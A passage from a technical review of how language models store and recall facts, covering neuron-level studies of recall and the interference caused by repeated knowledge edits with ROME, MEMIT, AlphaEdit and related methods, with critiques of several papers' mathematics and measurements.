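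The failure to find meaningful parts doesn't alone show that none exist. The experiments tested two hypotheses about a single relation in one model, and 1,500 facts place few constraints on 50,000 neurons. These neurons also process many other inputs, so one that looks arbitrary across athletes might follow a rule across a wider range of text. The argument also allows for parts that represent one entity. A person can name the step "This is Michael Jordan", even if it doesn't help the model recall any other athlete's sport.

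Some evidence for the argument comes from toy networks that learned arbitrary labels for pairs of integers. The team had all the data and knew that the labels followed no rule, but the networks were no easier to interpret. The team left these experiments out of the post on memorisation because the results were uniformly negative, so the experiments are hard to assess.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that memorised facts are entangled, because a lookup can allow precise edits even when it is impossible to describe briefly. For example, the linear memory with random keys has no meaningful intermediate steps, yet deleting one fact from it barely changes the others.

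### The verdict and the replies

In the first post, Nanda and colleagues said they had fallen short of their main goal. They recommended studying the vectors that the early layers produce and treating the layers as a lookup table. In a later comment, Nanda called the results "fairly negative". He still thought the analysis of the route through the model was good, but he took the project as a reason to give up on the most ambitious plans for reverse-engineering whole networks.

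The commenter LawrenceC agreed that large networks must do some pure memorisation, since they can reproduce arbitrary strings from their training data. He hoped that understanding a model would not require understanding this part of it. Another commenter, WCargo, suggested that the five layers might repeat the same computation with different arrangements of features. Nanda replied that the layers build on each other's results, as the experiment with cut connections had shown.

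Roger Dearnaley proposed using edits to find out how widely a model spreads one fact. He suggested retraining only the five MLP layers on all the athletes with one athlete's sport changed, penalising changes to the original weights, and seeing which weights moved. Repeating this for many athletes would show whether the changes occur in consistent places. Nanda objected that such training might add a new fact that overrides the old one instead of changing it, and that the model's behaviour would not reveal which had happened.

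### Recall as a sum of weak contributions

After the early layers produce a vector for the athlete, later parts of the model must turn it into an answer. The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can estimate how much each attention head or MLP layer adds to the score of a possible answer. Using this method, mainly on Pythia 2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found that the model combines several kinds of contribution, most of which could not produce the answer alone.

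Subject heads read attributes from the subject regardless of the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many answers of the right type, such as countries, and the subject has little effect on which ones. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final position also promote many answers of the right type.

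Suppose someone asks the model which country the Colosseum is in. As an example with invented numbers, the subject adds 2 points each to Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 2 points each to Italy and Spain. Italy wins with 4 points, while Rome and Spain have 2 each. If an intervention halves the subject's contribution, Italy still wins, but its lead over Spain shrinks from 2 points to 1.

One relation head in Pythia 2.8B contributes to answers about both sports and countries, so disabling it could weaken recall of facts that are unrelated to each other, even if their keys didn't overlap. The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten, so it is better evidence of what kinds of contribution exist than of how common each one is.

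### Returning to the neurons in 2025 and 2026

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave the Michael Jordan prompt to a different, 18-layer model. They replaced its MLP layers with a trained substitute that computes with a small number of active features, many of them easier to interpret than neurons. The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, and they traced two main paths to this answer. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either path strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path, much as additive recall would predict.

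The lookup at "Jordan" remained complicated even with these features. They included one for the pair "Michael Jordan", several for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. If the complexity came from the method, a better tool should give a cleaner picture, but here the improvement was only partial. However, the substitute is also imperfect, since even its largest version chose the same next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts.

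*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) locates the facts in the subject vectors instead. In small transformers trained on artificial facts, each subject's vector held all its attributes in superposition, and the MLP layer selected the one needed to answer the question. When the researchers replaced every fact with a new random one and rewrote the subject vectors to match, the unchanged MLP layer still achieved substantial accuracy, so it had learned to select attributes without memorising the facts. This solution is harder to apply to athletes, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" identifies the person on its own.

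*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) returns to the Jordan example with a simplified diagram that gives each feature its own neuron. It answers the objection from superposition by noting that a feature spread over several neurons still passes through a weight matrix in a well-defined way. This is true, but the activation function then acts on each neuron separately, and the DeepMind team could not work out this nonlinear step.

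The strongest recent evidence for meaningful neurons comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). The paper looks for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across different prompts. It tested 200 well-known people, places and other entities in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. The best candidate was in the first six layers for 99% of them.

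To test whether the model relies on these neurons, the researchers reversed the sign of a neuron's activation and increased its magnitude. When they set the Obama neuron to −3 times its normal activation, a score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression had a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 neurons.

They also replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to the average for many entities, and activated a single cell. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, and a right answer was among its top five tokens 63.3% of the time. When they activated another entity's cell instead, the rate was 1.8%. The researchers chose the activation strength that worked best for each entity, which probably inflates the 63.3% figure. The effects were weaker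 and less consistent in other model families.

Yona and colleagues describe these cells as access points to facts stored elsewhere in the network, and the cells don't explain how a model gets from Michael Jordan to basketball. But they are the kind of entity-specific part that the memorisation argument allows for, and they show that the failure in Pythia 2.8B does not occur in every model. They also suggest a different kind of entanglement from the one in the Jordan experiment. Suppressing an entity cell impairs many facts about one entity together, whereas the nine facts about Jordan depended on largely different neurons. The two studies used different models and interventions, though, and reversing a neuron's sign is much more drastic than setting it to its average.

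Some entities also share a cell. Yona and colleagues list the same cell for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the same cell for Japan and the Empire of Japan. The entities in each pair are related, but their names also end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name. Suppressing the Madrid cell would probably disturb facts about both the city and the club, whether the model has linked the two or its early layers do not yet distinguish them.

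## Why repeated ROME edits damage other facts

ROME needs only the subject's key in one MLP layer and a new value, so an editor can change a fact without understanding the neurons that look it up. One edit usually works, but many edits in a row also make the model lose facts that nobody meant to change. Hu and colleagues attribute this to superposition. Their formula for the damage is correct, and it shows that some damage is unavoidable in a crowded memory. It is less clear how much of the observed damage this explains, since better editing methods avoid a large part of the damage in the same models.

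### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

*O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) describes how ROME obtains the key and the value for an edit to W, the second matrix of an MLP layer. To edit "The president of the US is", ROME puts several different texts before the prompt and averages the activations inside the layer at the subject's last token ("US") to get the key k. It then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs v at that token, while penalising changes to the model's general description of the subject. Only this search involves training. ROME then updates W in one calculation.

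The calculation treats W as a linear memory. Let the columns of K be the stored keys and the columns of V their values, and assume that W is already the best least-squares fit, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that keeps ŴK as close to V as possible while returning exactly v for k. Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ,

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the equation for W and writing C for KKᵀ leaves

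Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The condition Ŵk = v determines Λ. Without C⁻¹, the update would be the simple edit that moved Paris to Italy in the three-fact memory. C measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction, so multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the edit towards directions that few stored keys use.

MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It doesn't insist on exactly v. Instead it balances the error on the new facts against the error on the old ones. For one fact in one layer, its update is

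(v − Wk) kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹,

where C now includes a weight for how much the old facts count. A little algebra shows that this is ROME's update multiplied by h/(1 + h), where h = kᵀC⁻¹k. Given the same v, MEMIT therefore makes a smaller change but disturbs other facts in the same proportions.

### The interference coefficient

To find out what an edit to fact i does to fact j, Hu and colleagues multiply the update by the key of fact j. The value of fact j changes by

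p(i, j) (vᵢ − Wkᵢ), where p(i, j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ.

The term in brackets is the correction for the edited fact, and p is the share of it that fact j receives, so fact j keeps its value if p is 0. These disturbances add up over a series of edits. Later edits also disturb earlier ones, so the first edited fact is disturbed the most and the last not at all.

The formula is easier to picture after whitening, which replaces each key k with C^(−½)k. Suppose the squares of all the stored keys' coordinates add up to 100 along one axis and to 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so the squares add up to 1 along both axes. After whitening, p is the dot product of the two keys divided by the squared length of the edited one. Because whitened keys differ in length, p(i, j) and p(j, i) can differ.

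### Measurements on 128 facts

Hu and colleagues computed p for 128 facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset for testing edits. They chose the facts at random from those that all their models completed correctly and took each key at the subject's last token. They used 11 models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. All are small or old by present standards.

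In every layer of every model, some pairs of different facts had p clearly above or below zero. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Hu and colleagues summarised this shape with kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare extreme values. Within a model family, kurtosis tended to rise with size, which they took as evidence that keys are closer to perpendicular in larger models. In the two Llama 3 models, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between the original keys did not.

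They also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME while tracking its confidence in unrelated facts. The confidence fell step by step until the model had forgotten them. Cai and Cao report results for ROME on Mistral-7B. After 200 edits, its reliability score, which measures whether the edits succeed, was 0.72, and its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 0.31. After 1,000 edits, the scores were 0.28 and 0.06.

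### How much interference crowding forces

Whether superposition can explain why repeated editing fails depends on how large p must be in a crowded memory. Hu and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows from their formula.

Suppose that C comes from n stored keys, all counted equally, in a space with d dimensions. Here d is the inner width of the MLP layer, since that is where the keys are. Adding up the squares of p(i, j) over all the stored facts j gives

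Σ p(i, j)² = kᵢᵀC⁻¹ (Σ kⱼkⱼᵀ) C⁻¹kᵢ / hᵢ² = hᵢ / hᵢ² = 1/hᵢ,

where hᵢ = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ and the sum in the middle is C itself. The edited fact accounts for 1 of this total, which leaves 1/hᵢ − 1 for all the others. If the keys span the space, the n values of h add up to d, so their average is d/n. When they are all equal, the squared interference of one edit sums to

n/d − 1.

When they are unequal, the average over all possible edits is higher. If n is much larger than d, each fact's share is about 1/d and a typical p is about 1/√d. For a width d of 10,000, a typical p is about 0.01.

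If the keys are linearly independent, which requires n to be at most d, every h equals 1 and the sum is zero, so ROME changes only the edited fact, even if the keys overlap. (When n is smaller than d, C is invertible only within the space that the keys span.)

Both results hold in the three-fact memory. For the three keys in a plane, C is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so C⁻¹ doesn't change the direction of the edit. Each p is −½, and their squares add up to ½, which is 3/2 − 1. With three independent keys in three dimensions, C⁻¹k₁ lies along the vector u that allowed a clean edit, and both values of p are zero.

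ROME minimises the total disturbance to the stored facts, so no other linear edit that achieves the same change could disturb them less overall. The capacity explanation is right to the extent that an average edit to a linear memory with more facts (n) than dimensions (d) must cause a total disturbance of n/d − 1. But this total can be spread over many facts, so that each changes very little.

ROME doesn't have access to the stored keys, so Hu and colleagues, like other users of the method, estimated C from the activations that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. This is a poor substitute for a list of facts, because an edit based on this C protects whatever is common in Wikipedia. Editing a fact about one rarely mentioned athlete may therefore disturb facts about another more than necessary. The inner layers of these models have thousands of dimensions, so 128 different keys are very probably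 linearly independent. If they are, an edit could change one fact and leave the other 127 exactly as they were. ROME does disturb these facts, as the non-zero values of p show, but that doesn't mean the facts are inseparable.

### From one edit to hundreds

Hu and colleagues found that p is centred on zero, so disturbances in unrelated directions partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of edits. They nevertheless expect interference to grow linearly, which would happen if successive disturbances pointed the same way. If L is the length of a typical correction relative to the value it disturbs, the damage to a fact after T edits is roughly L√(T/d) times the length of that value.

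With d = 10,000, the damage would become as large as the value itself after about 10,000 edits if L = 1, but after only 100 if L = 10. Hu and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT make models unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. On this rough estimate, the minimum interference from crowding can explain such early failure only if the corrections are very large or keep pointing in similar directions, both of which depend on the editing method.

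### Names that end in the same token

The largest values of p may not show that models tie related facts together. For four models, Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest values in layer 0, the first MLP layer. In GPT-J, the top 14 are all 1.00 and the next is 0.13. These 14 values come from seven pairs of facts, each counted in both directions. One pair is Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. Another is Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which come from different companies. The others are Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov, Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia, Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan, and the University of Washington paired with itself, because the data state its location twice.

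Hu and colleagues explain these values by the close relation between the facts. But in all seven pairs, the names also appear to end in the same token, such as "ovsky", "aud" or "1". GPT-J is usually described as running attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input in each layer. The first MLP layer would then receive only the last token of the name, before attention has added information from earlier tokens, so it would treat Mayakovsky and Bukovsky alike.

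This is an inference, because Hu and colleagues don't list the tokens, but their figures support it. If p is exactly 1 in both directions, the two keys must be identical, whereas crowding would normally produce only partial overlap. The two prompts about Croatia begin with different words, yet p is still 1.00, so the earlier words apparently have no effect. In GPT-2, where attention comes before the MLP, six of the seven pairs score between 0.68 and 0.98. The University of Washington pair still scores 1.00, and its two prompts are the same up to the end of the name.

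Hu and colleagues warn that giving Mayakovsky a new native language in this layer would give Bukovsky the same one. They are probably right, because the layer cannot distinguish between them. This side effect would not come from crowding or from a learned relation between the two men. It also does little to explain the damage from ROME, because ROME normally edits a model's middle layers, after attention has combined the parts of a name.

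The shared endings also distort the kurtosis. Without its diagonal, a 128-by-128 matrix has 16,256 entries. If they were all Gaussian noise, the kurtosis would be 3 at any noise level. Changing 14 of them to 1 raises it to about 78 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and to about 540 if it is 0.02. A high kurtosis may therefore reflect a few identical keys when the other entries are close to zero.

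Background values of p may well be lower in larger models, as Hu and colleagues believe, but the spread of p without the identical keys would be a better test. Their tables contain a few suitable pairs, such as Windows 2000 and Windows Vista, which don't share an ending. That pair's p was 0.68 in the smallest GPT-2 model. In the largest of the three, the pair was not in the top 20, so its p was at most 0.35. For Internet Explorer 5 and 6, p rose from 0.71 in the smallest model to 0.94 in the middle one, then fell to 0.50 in the largest.

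Hu and colleagues also found lower kurtosis in later layers and concluded that superposition is stronger there. But in later layers the keys also reflect the rest of each name, so keys that were identical in layer 0 now differ. This would lower the kurtosis even if typical interference stayed the same.

### Keeping edits away from stored keys

A direct way to test whether the editing method causes the damage is to improve the method and keep the model the same. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this by restricting each edit to directions that stored facts hardly use. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each measures how large the keys' components are along it. AlphaEdit keeps only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01, builds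 a matrix P that projects onto them, and requires every update to have the form ΔP. If those eigenvalues were exactly zero, ΔPK₀ would be zero, and the edit would not change the values of the sampled facts.

Fang and colleagues present this as a theoretical guarantee, but they note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. The 100,000 keys far outnumber the dimensions, so they may span the whole space and leave no direction entirely unused. In that case the guarantee is only approximate, and it works because real keys are concentrated in some directions and nearly absent from others. ROME already uses this unevenness by weighting each direction by the inverse of its use, while AlphaEdit blocks all changes along the heavily used directions.

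Closing them has a cost, which is easiest to see in the first edit of a single fact. The AlphaEdit update then reduces to

(v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + s),

where s is the squared length of Pk, the part of the key in the permitted directions. The edit moves the fact's value by a fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended correction. If s is 4, the fact gets 80% of the correction, and if s is 0.25, only 20%. A fact whose key lies almost entirely in protected directions is therefore hard to change. Later edits must also share the same permitted directions, so AlphaEdit adds a penalty for disturbing the facts it has already edited.

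Fang and colleagues compared ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits from CounterFact. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so random choice would score 50%. In Llama 3 8B, ROME reached 64%, MEMIT 66% and AlphaEdit 99%. Specificity, which measures whether answers about neighbouring subjects stay correct, fell from 89% before editing to 49% with ROME, 52% with MEMIT and 68% with AlphaEdit. MEMIT did better in GPT-J, where it matched AlphaEdit's efficacy of about 99% but had a specificity of 64%, against 75% for AlphaEdit.

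The editing methods started from the same weights, so the models had the same width and stored facts before editing. The large differences between the edited models must therefore come from the methods. Much of the damage from ROME and MEMIT at 2,000 edits was avoidable.

Llama 3 still lost about 22 points of specificity with AlphaEdit. CounterFact measures specificity by testing the same relation on entities closely related to the edited subject. The keys for these entities probably resemble the edited key even in the directions AlphaEdit allows edits to use, and protecting a sample of Wikipedia facts does little for them. These results don't show whether a better projection would protect the related entities or whether the model really treats them as alike.

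### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested at most 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated their experiments with the original code and extended them to 10,000 edits. At 2,000 edits, the efficacy and specificity scores closely matched the original ones. The table gives the study's efficacy scores on CounterFact, in percent.

| Model | Before | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
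|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 97 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 99 | 49 | 69 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22 | 100 | 49 | 48 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 100 | 48 | 98 |

At 5,000 edits all four models were close to 50%. Specificity was also near 50%, so the models seem to have lost the ability to prefer either answer, rather than kept half of the edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the directions AlphaEdit permits may have filled up. That would be a capacity limit that depends on how many directions AlphaEdit leaves open.

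GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with this idea, because a memory that is full at 5,000 facts should not work again after another 5,000. GPT-J also declined only gradually on tests of general ability. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether its recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, and the same doubt applies to its collapse at 5,000. The evidence from Llama 3 8B is more consistent. Over the 10,000 edits, its score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on yes-or-no reading questions.

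The quality of edited models' text is another open problem. In the reproduction, the text was incoherent after 2,000 edits, even though the probability-based scores were excellent. Suresh and Hariharan found a possible fault in the text-generation code, but the output remained poor after they replaced that code. They could not determine whether the editing or the software was responsible.

AlphaEdit's results on other models varied widely. Qwen2.5-3B reached an efficacy of 99.8% after 2,000 edits, and its specificity fell only from 84% to 80%. AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2 2B, with an efficacy of 45%. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that a change to W has a proportional effect. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but this is weak evidence about the method because Phi-3 barely distinguished right answers from wrong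 ones in this test even before editing.

### Updates that point in the same direction

Cai and Cao's O-Edit restricts what an update writes into the layer's output, whereas AlphaEdit restricts which keys the update responds to. O-Edit keeps a running sum of past updates and extracts the main output directions of that sum. When it searches for the next value v, it penalizes writing along those directions and along directions important to the model's original knowledge, which it estimates from gradients on Wikipedia text. A stricter version, O-Edit+, computes the update first and then subtracts its components along both sets of directions. Cai and Cao report that their approach supports thousands of edits and performs on average 4.2 times better than existing methods.

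O-Edit doesn't aim to reduce p, so another fact may still receive a share of every correction. It aims to make these shares perpendicular to each other so that they add up more slowly. A hundred equal, mutually perpendicular disturbances add up to only 10 times the size of one, compared with 100 times if they all point in the same direction. A layer's output has a limited number of perpendicular directions, so this protection must also weaken eventually.

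Measurements from May 2026 suggest that successive updates can line up. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made ten edits in a row to BLIP2-OPT, a model that answers questions about images, and recorded which weights changed the most in each edit. The early edits changed different sets of weights, but later ones repeatedly changed the same small set, which they call an "edit core". The late updates also pointed in nearly the same direction, and this similarity decreased only slowly as the gap between edits grew. Disturbances from such updates would accumulate instead of cancelling.

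This experiment used MEND, an editor in which a separate trained network converts gradients into weight changes. MEND might produce similar updates because of how it was trained, and ROME computes its updates differently, so ten edits to one multimodal model are only weak evidence about ROME. If ROME showed the same pattern, that would favour the explanation that the editing method causes the crowding, because it would be reusing a few weights while others were available. To address the crowding, Li and colleagues fix a small set of perpendicular directions in advance and penalise those that earlier edits have used heavily. They report better results than existing editors on several multimodal models.

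### A proposed limit of 13 edits

The strongest claim for the capacity explanation also dates from May 2026. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that no editing method can change a fact reliably and leave all others alone in a model with superposition. The argument assumes a linear memory with n keys in d dimensions, where the ratio α = n/d is above 1 and the overlap between any two keys is at most c/√d for some constant c. It concludes that an edit disturbs the average other fact by at least

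(c/√d) (1 − 1/α)

times the length of the correction. Adding this up over many edits gives a budget, after which the total disturbance exceeds a chosen tolerance. For Llama 2 7B, an older model, Guo calculates a budget of about 13 edits.

The proof has a gap because it assumes only that overlaps are no larger than c/√d, but then uses c/√d as a lower bound. A weaker result does follow from the calculation for ROME above: for any linear edit that achieves the full change, the average squared disturbance is at least about (1 − 1/α)/d times the squared length of the correction. This is an average over facts, so an edit can still affect a few facts strongly and most of them hardly at all.

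The way Guo gets from one edit to a budget is also doubtful. If the edits are independent, as Guo describes them, the squares of the disturbances should add up, but the budget formula adds the disturbances themselves. Adding squares with Guo's own figures for Llama 2 gives a budget of about 85. The calculation also uses the width of the residual stream, 4,096, with α = 2.1, which implies about 8,600 stored keys. ROME's keys belong to the inner layer of the MLP, which is usually several times wider. All 8,600 keys could be linearly independent in that layer, which would remove the supposed impossibility.

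Guo's experiments do show rapid damage from ROME. The edited Llama 2 retained 91% of 5,000 unrelated trivia facts after 10 edits, 84% after 15 and 58% after 50. Retention fell below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, close to the predicted 13, but this match is partly a result of Guo setting the tolerance at the point where such losses become measurable. For MEMIT, which spread its edits over three layers, the prediction was about 38 edits, but retention had already fallen to 84% after 25.

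Guo presents the budget as a limit for any editing method, including future ones. Yet Qwen2.5-3B lost only four points of specificity after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit. CounterFact specificity and trivia retention are different tests, but such a small loss is hard to reconcile with a general limit anywhere near 13.

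## Predicting which of 11,427 facts an edit will disturb

An edit usually disturbs a few facts strongly and most others hardly at all. If researchers could tell in advance which facts are at risk, they could protect them during the edit or check them afterwards. GradSim and CLaRE are two methods for predicting this from the unedited model. CLaRE's predictions agree well with the measured disturbances in three small or older models. The reason for this agreement is less clear, because two facts can look similar inside a model either when they are related or when their prompts use the same words.

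### What should change and what should stay

Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Some of the model's other answers should then change, and others should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests both. It contains 4,000 edits and six kinds of test question, with an average of about 19 to 27 questions per edit.

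| Kind of question | Example after the edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Changes |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Changes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Changes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | Stays |
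| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 27% of the questions about logical consequences. It was still correct on only 38% of the other facts about the edited subject, which should have stayed the same. MEMIT's results were similar, at 29% and 39%.

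Gaps in the model's knowledge don't explain all of these failures. When the researchers left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", LLaMA 7B scored 29 points higher on average than after a ROME edit. The unedited model could work out many consequences that the ROME-edited model missed. This supports the view that the editing method is responsible for missing ripple effects, although it doesn't show that any change to the weights would do as well as the prompt.

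### GradSim

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed predicting ripple effects from gradients. The gradient of a fact lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of the fact's answer. GradSim is the cosine between two such lists:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

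where q is a question and a is its answer. If training moves the weights a small distance along the first gradient, the probability of the second answer changes in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Facts with a high GradSim should therefore move together.

Qin and colleagues tested this on RippleEdits with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. For facts that should change, the correlation between GradSim and success reached 0.85. The data formed two clusters, probably successful and failed edits, and the gap between them may account for part of this correlation. For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation.

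The algebra of a single MLP layer suggests a reason. If only one token position matters, the gradient for the layer's second matrix is gkᵀ, where k is the fact's key and g is the direction in which the layer's output must move to make the answer more likely. The cosine between two such gradients is

cos(g₁, g₂) × cos(k₁, k₂).

GradSim is high only if both the keys and the required outputs are similar. If two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.8 but the required outputs are perpendicular, GradSim is zero, yet an edit that writes through the first key still affects the second fact and can damage it. This description of GradSim is only an approximation, because real gradients cover many positions and layers.

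### CLaRE

RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited one, so it doesn't check, for instance, whether an edit to the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, argued that edits also damage seemingly unrelated facts if the model represents them similarly to the edited one. Their results were mixed. They based their measure of damage on how poorly the model predicted each fact. After 200 ROME edits to randomly chosen facts, it was about 360 for the facts most similar to the edited ones and about 416 for facts with no connection to the edits in their similarity graph.

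Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, examined the idea on a larger scale. They collected 11,427 facts from three existing datasets, including RippleEdits. The facts concern 6,140 subjects and use 212 prompt formats. Their predictor is

CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ),

where h is the residual stream at the last token of the subject. They read it in a single layer about a third of the way through the model, at the end of the range of layers that earlier experiments had identified as most important for recalling facts. In Llama 3 8B, each fact's vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for its gradient. With such small vectors, they could compare all 65 million pairs in the collection.

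To test the predictor, they selected 1,000 pairs of facts for each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with each pair made up of a fact to edit and a control fact that should stay the same. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods that restrain the weight update, PRUNE and RECT. They compared each predictor with two measures of how far the control fact had moved. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the five editors, where 1 means the predictor put the pairs in exactly the right order and 0 means it did no better than a random order.

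| Model | Logit shift: CLaRE | Logit shift: GradSim | Answer's log-probability: CLaRE | Answer's log-probability: GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

CLaRE did better in every combination of model, editor and measure. However, Baser and colleagues chose pairs whose logit shifts in a trial with AlphaEdit covered a wide range. Most pairs in the full collection have CLaRE scores between 0.2 and 0.6, where edits had little effect, so the correlation for randomly chosen pairs would probably be lower. The figures for Llama 3 are also uncertain, because a layer-by-layer analysis of what should be the same pairs and editors found a correlation with the logit shift of only 0.62 to 0.71. The paper does not explain the difference.

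The comparison may also be unfair to GradSim. Both measures record the size of a change but not its direction, and a strongly negative GradSim predicts a large change in the opposite direction. If the researchers ranked pairs by the signed cosine, as the definition suggests, they put such pairs at the bottom of the ranking instead of near the top, where they belonged.

### What a logit shift measures

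Logits are the token scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logit shift is the length of the difference between the scores before and after an edit:

‖f(q) − f′(q)‖ = √(sum of the squared changes in all the scores).

A large shift doesn't always change the answer. If an edit adds 1 to every score in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the shift is about 224, but the probabilities stay the same. Conversely, if "France" leads "Italy" by 0.1, lowering the score for "France" by 0.1 and raising the score for "Italy" by 0.1 changes the answer with a shift of only 0.14.

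The other measure, the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer, is more relevant to recall, but it also doesn't show whether the answer changed. A fall from 90% to 60% counts as 0.41, although the original answer must still be the most likely one, and a rise from 60% to 90% counts the same.

A change in log-probability that looks small can be a large change in probability. Baser and colleagues list several pairs of facts as examples of high similarity with minimal ripple effects. In one of them, they changed the official language of Germany to English in Llama 3, and the log-probability of "Polish" as the language of Poland moved by 1.43, which changes the probability by a factor of about four. In a clearer example, they changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT-2 XL, and the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden moved by only 0.07, even though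 the pair had a CLaRE score of 0.88.

High similarity therefore indicates a risk of damage but does not guarantee it. Effects were small for most pairs with scores below about 0.7, but above that they rose sharply and became more variable. CLaRE can thus help rank the facts at risk, but how much they change depends partly on the editor. For strongly overlapping facts, ROME and PRUNE often caused larger shifts than MEMIT and RECT.

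In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J with five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and directly counted changed answers among the facts around each edit. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 63% of the facts that should have changed, but its answers also changed for 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

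Unwanted changes became more common as the keys became more alike. Wanted changes were most common at moderate key similarity and could become rarer when the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers. Gradient similarity showed almost the reverse pattern. It was associated with wanted changes for most editors, but only weakly with unwanted ones. This fits the product of two cosines above, in which similar keys let an edit reach another fact and similar output directions help it produce the right change there.

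### The most connected facts

Baser and colleagues also built graphs by linking any two facts with a CLaRE score above 0.7. In GPT-2 XL, the most connected fact is the name of Spain's head of government, with 296 links. Of the 50 most connected facts, 48 are about countries, mainly their leaders, official languages, capitals and currencies. In Llama 3, 44 of the top 50 are about countries, but the graph is much sparser, and the most connected fact, Poland's head of government, has only 89 links.

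In GPT-J, by contrast, the 50 most connected facts all concern film stars and singers. Kate Winslet's citizenship comes first with 1,257 neighbours, about 11% of the collection, followed by the places where Audrey Hepburn was buried, born and died. Countries are therefore not prominent in all three models, let alone in language models generally.

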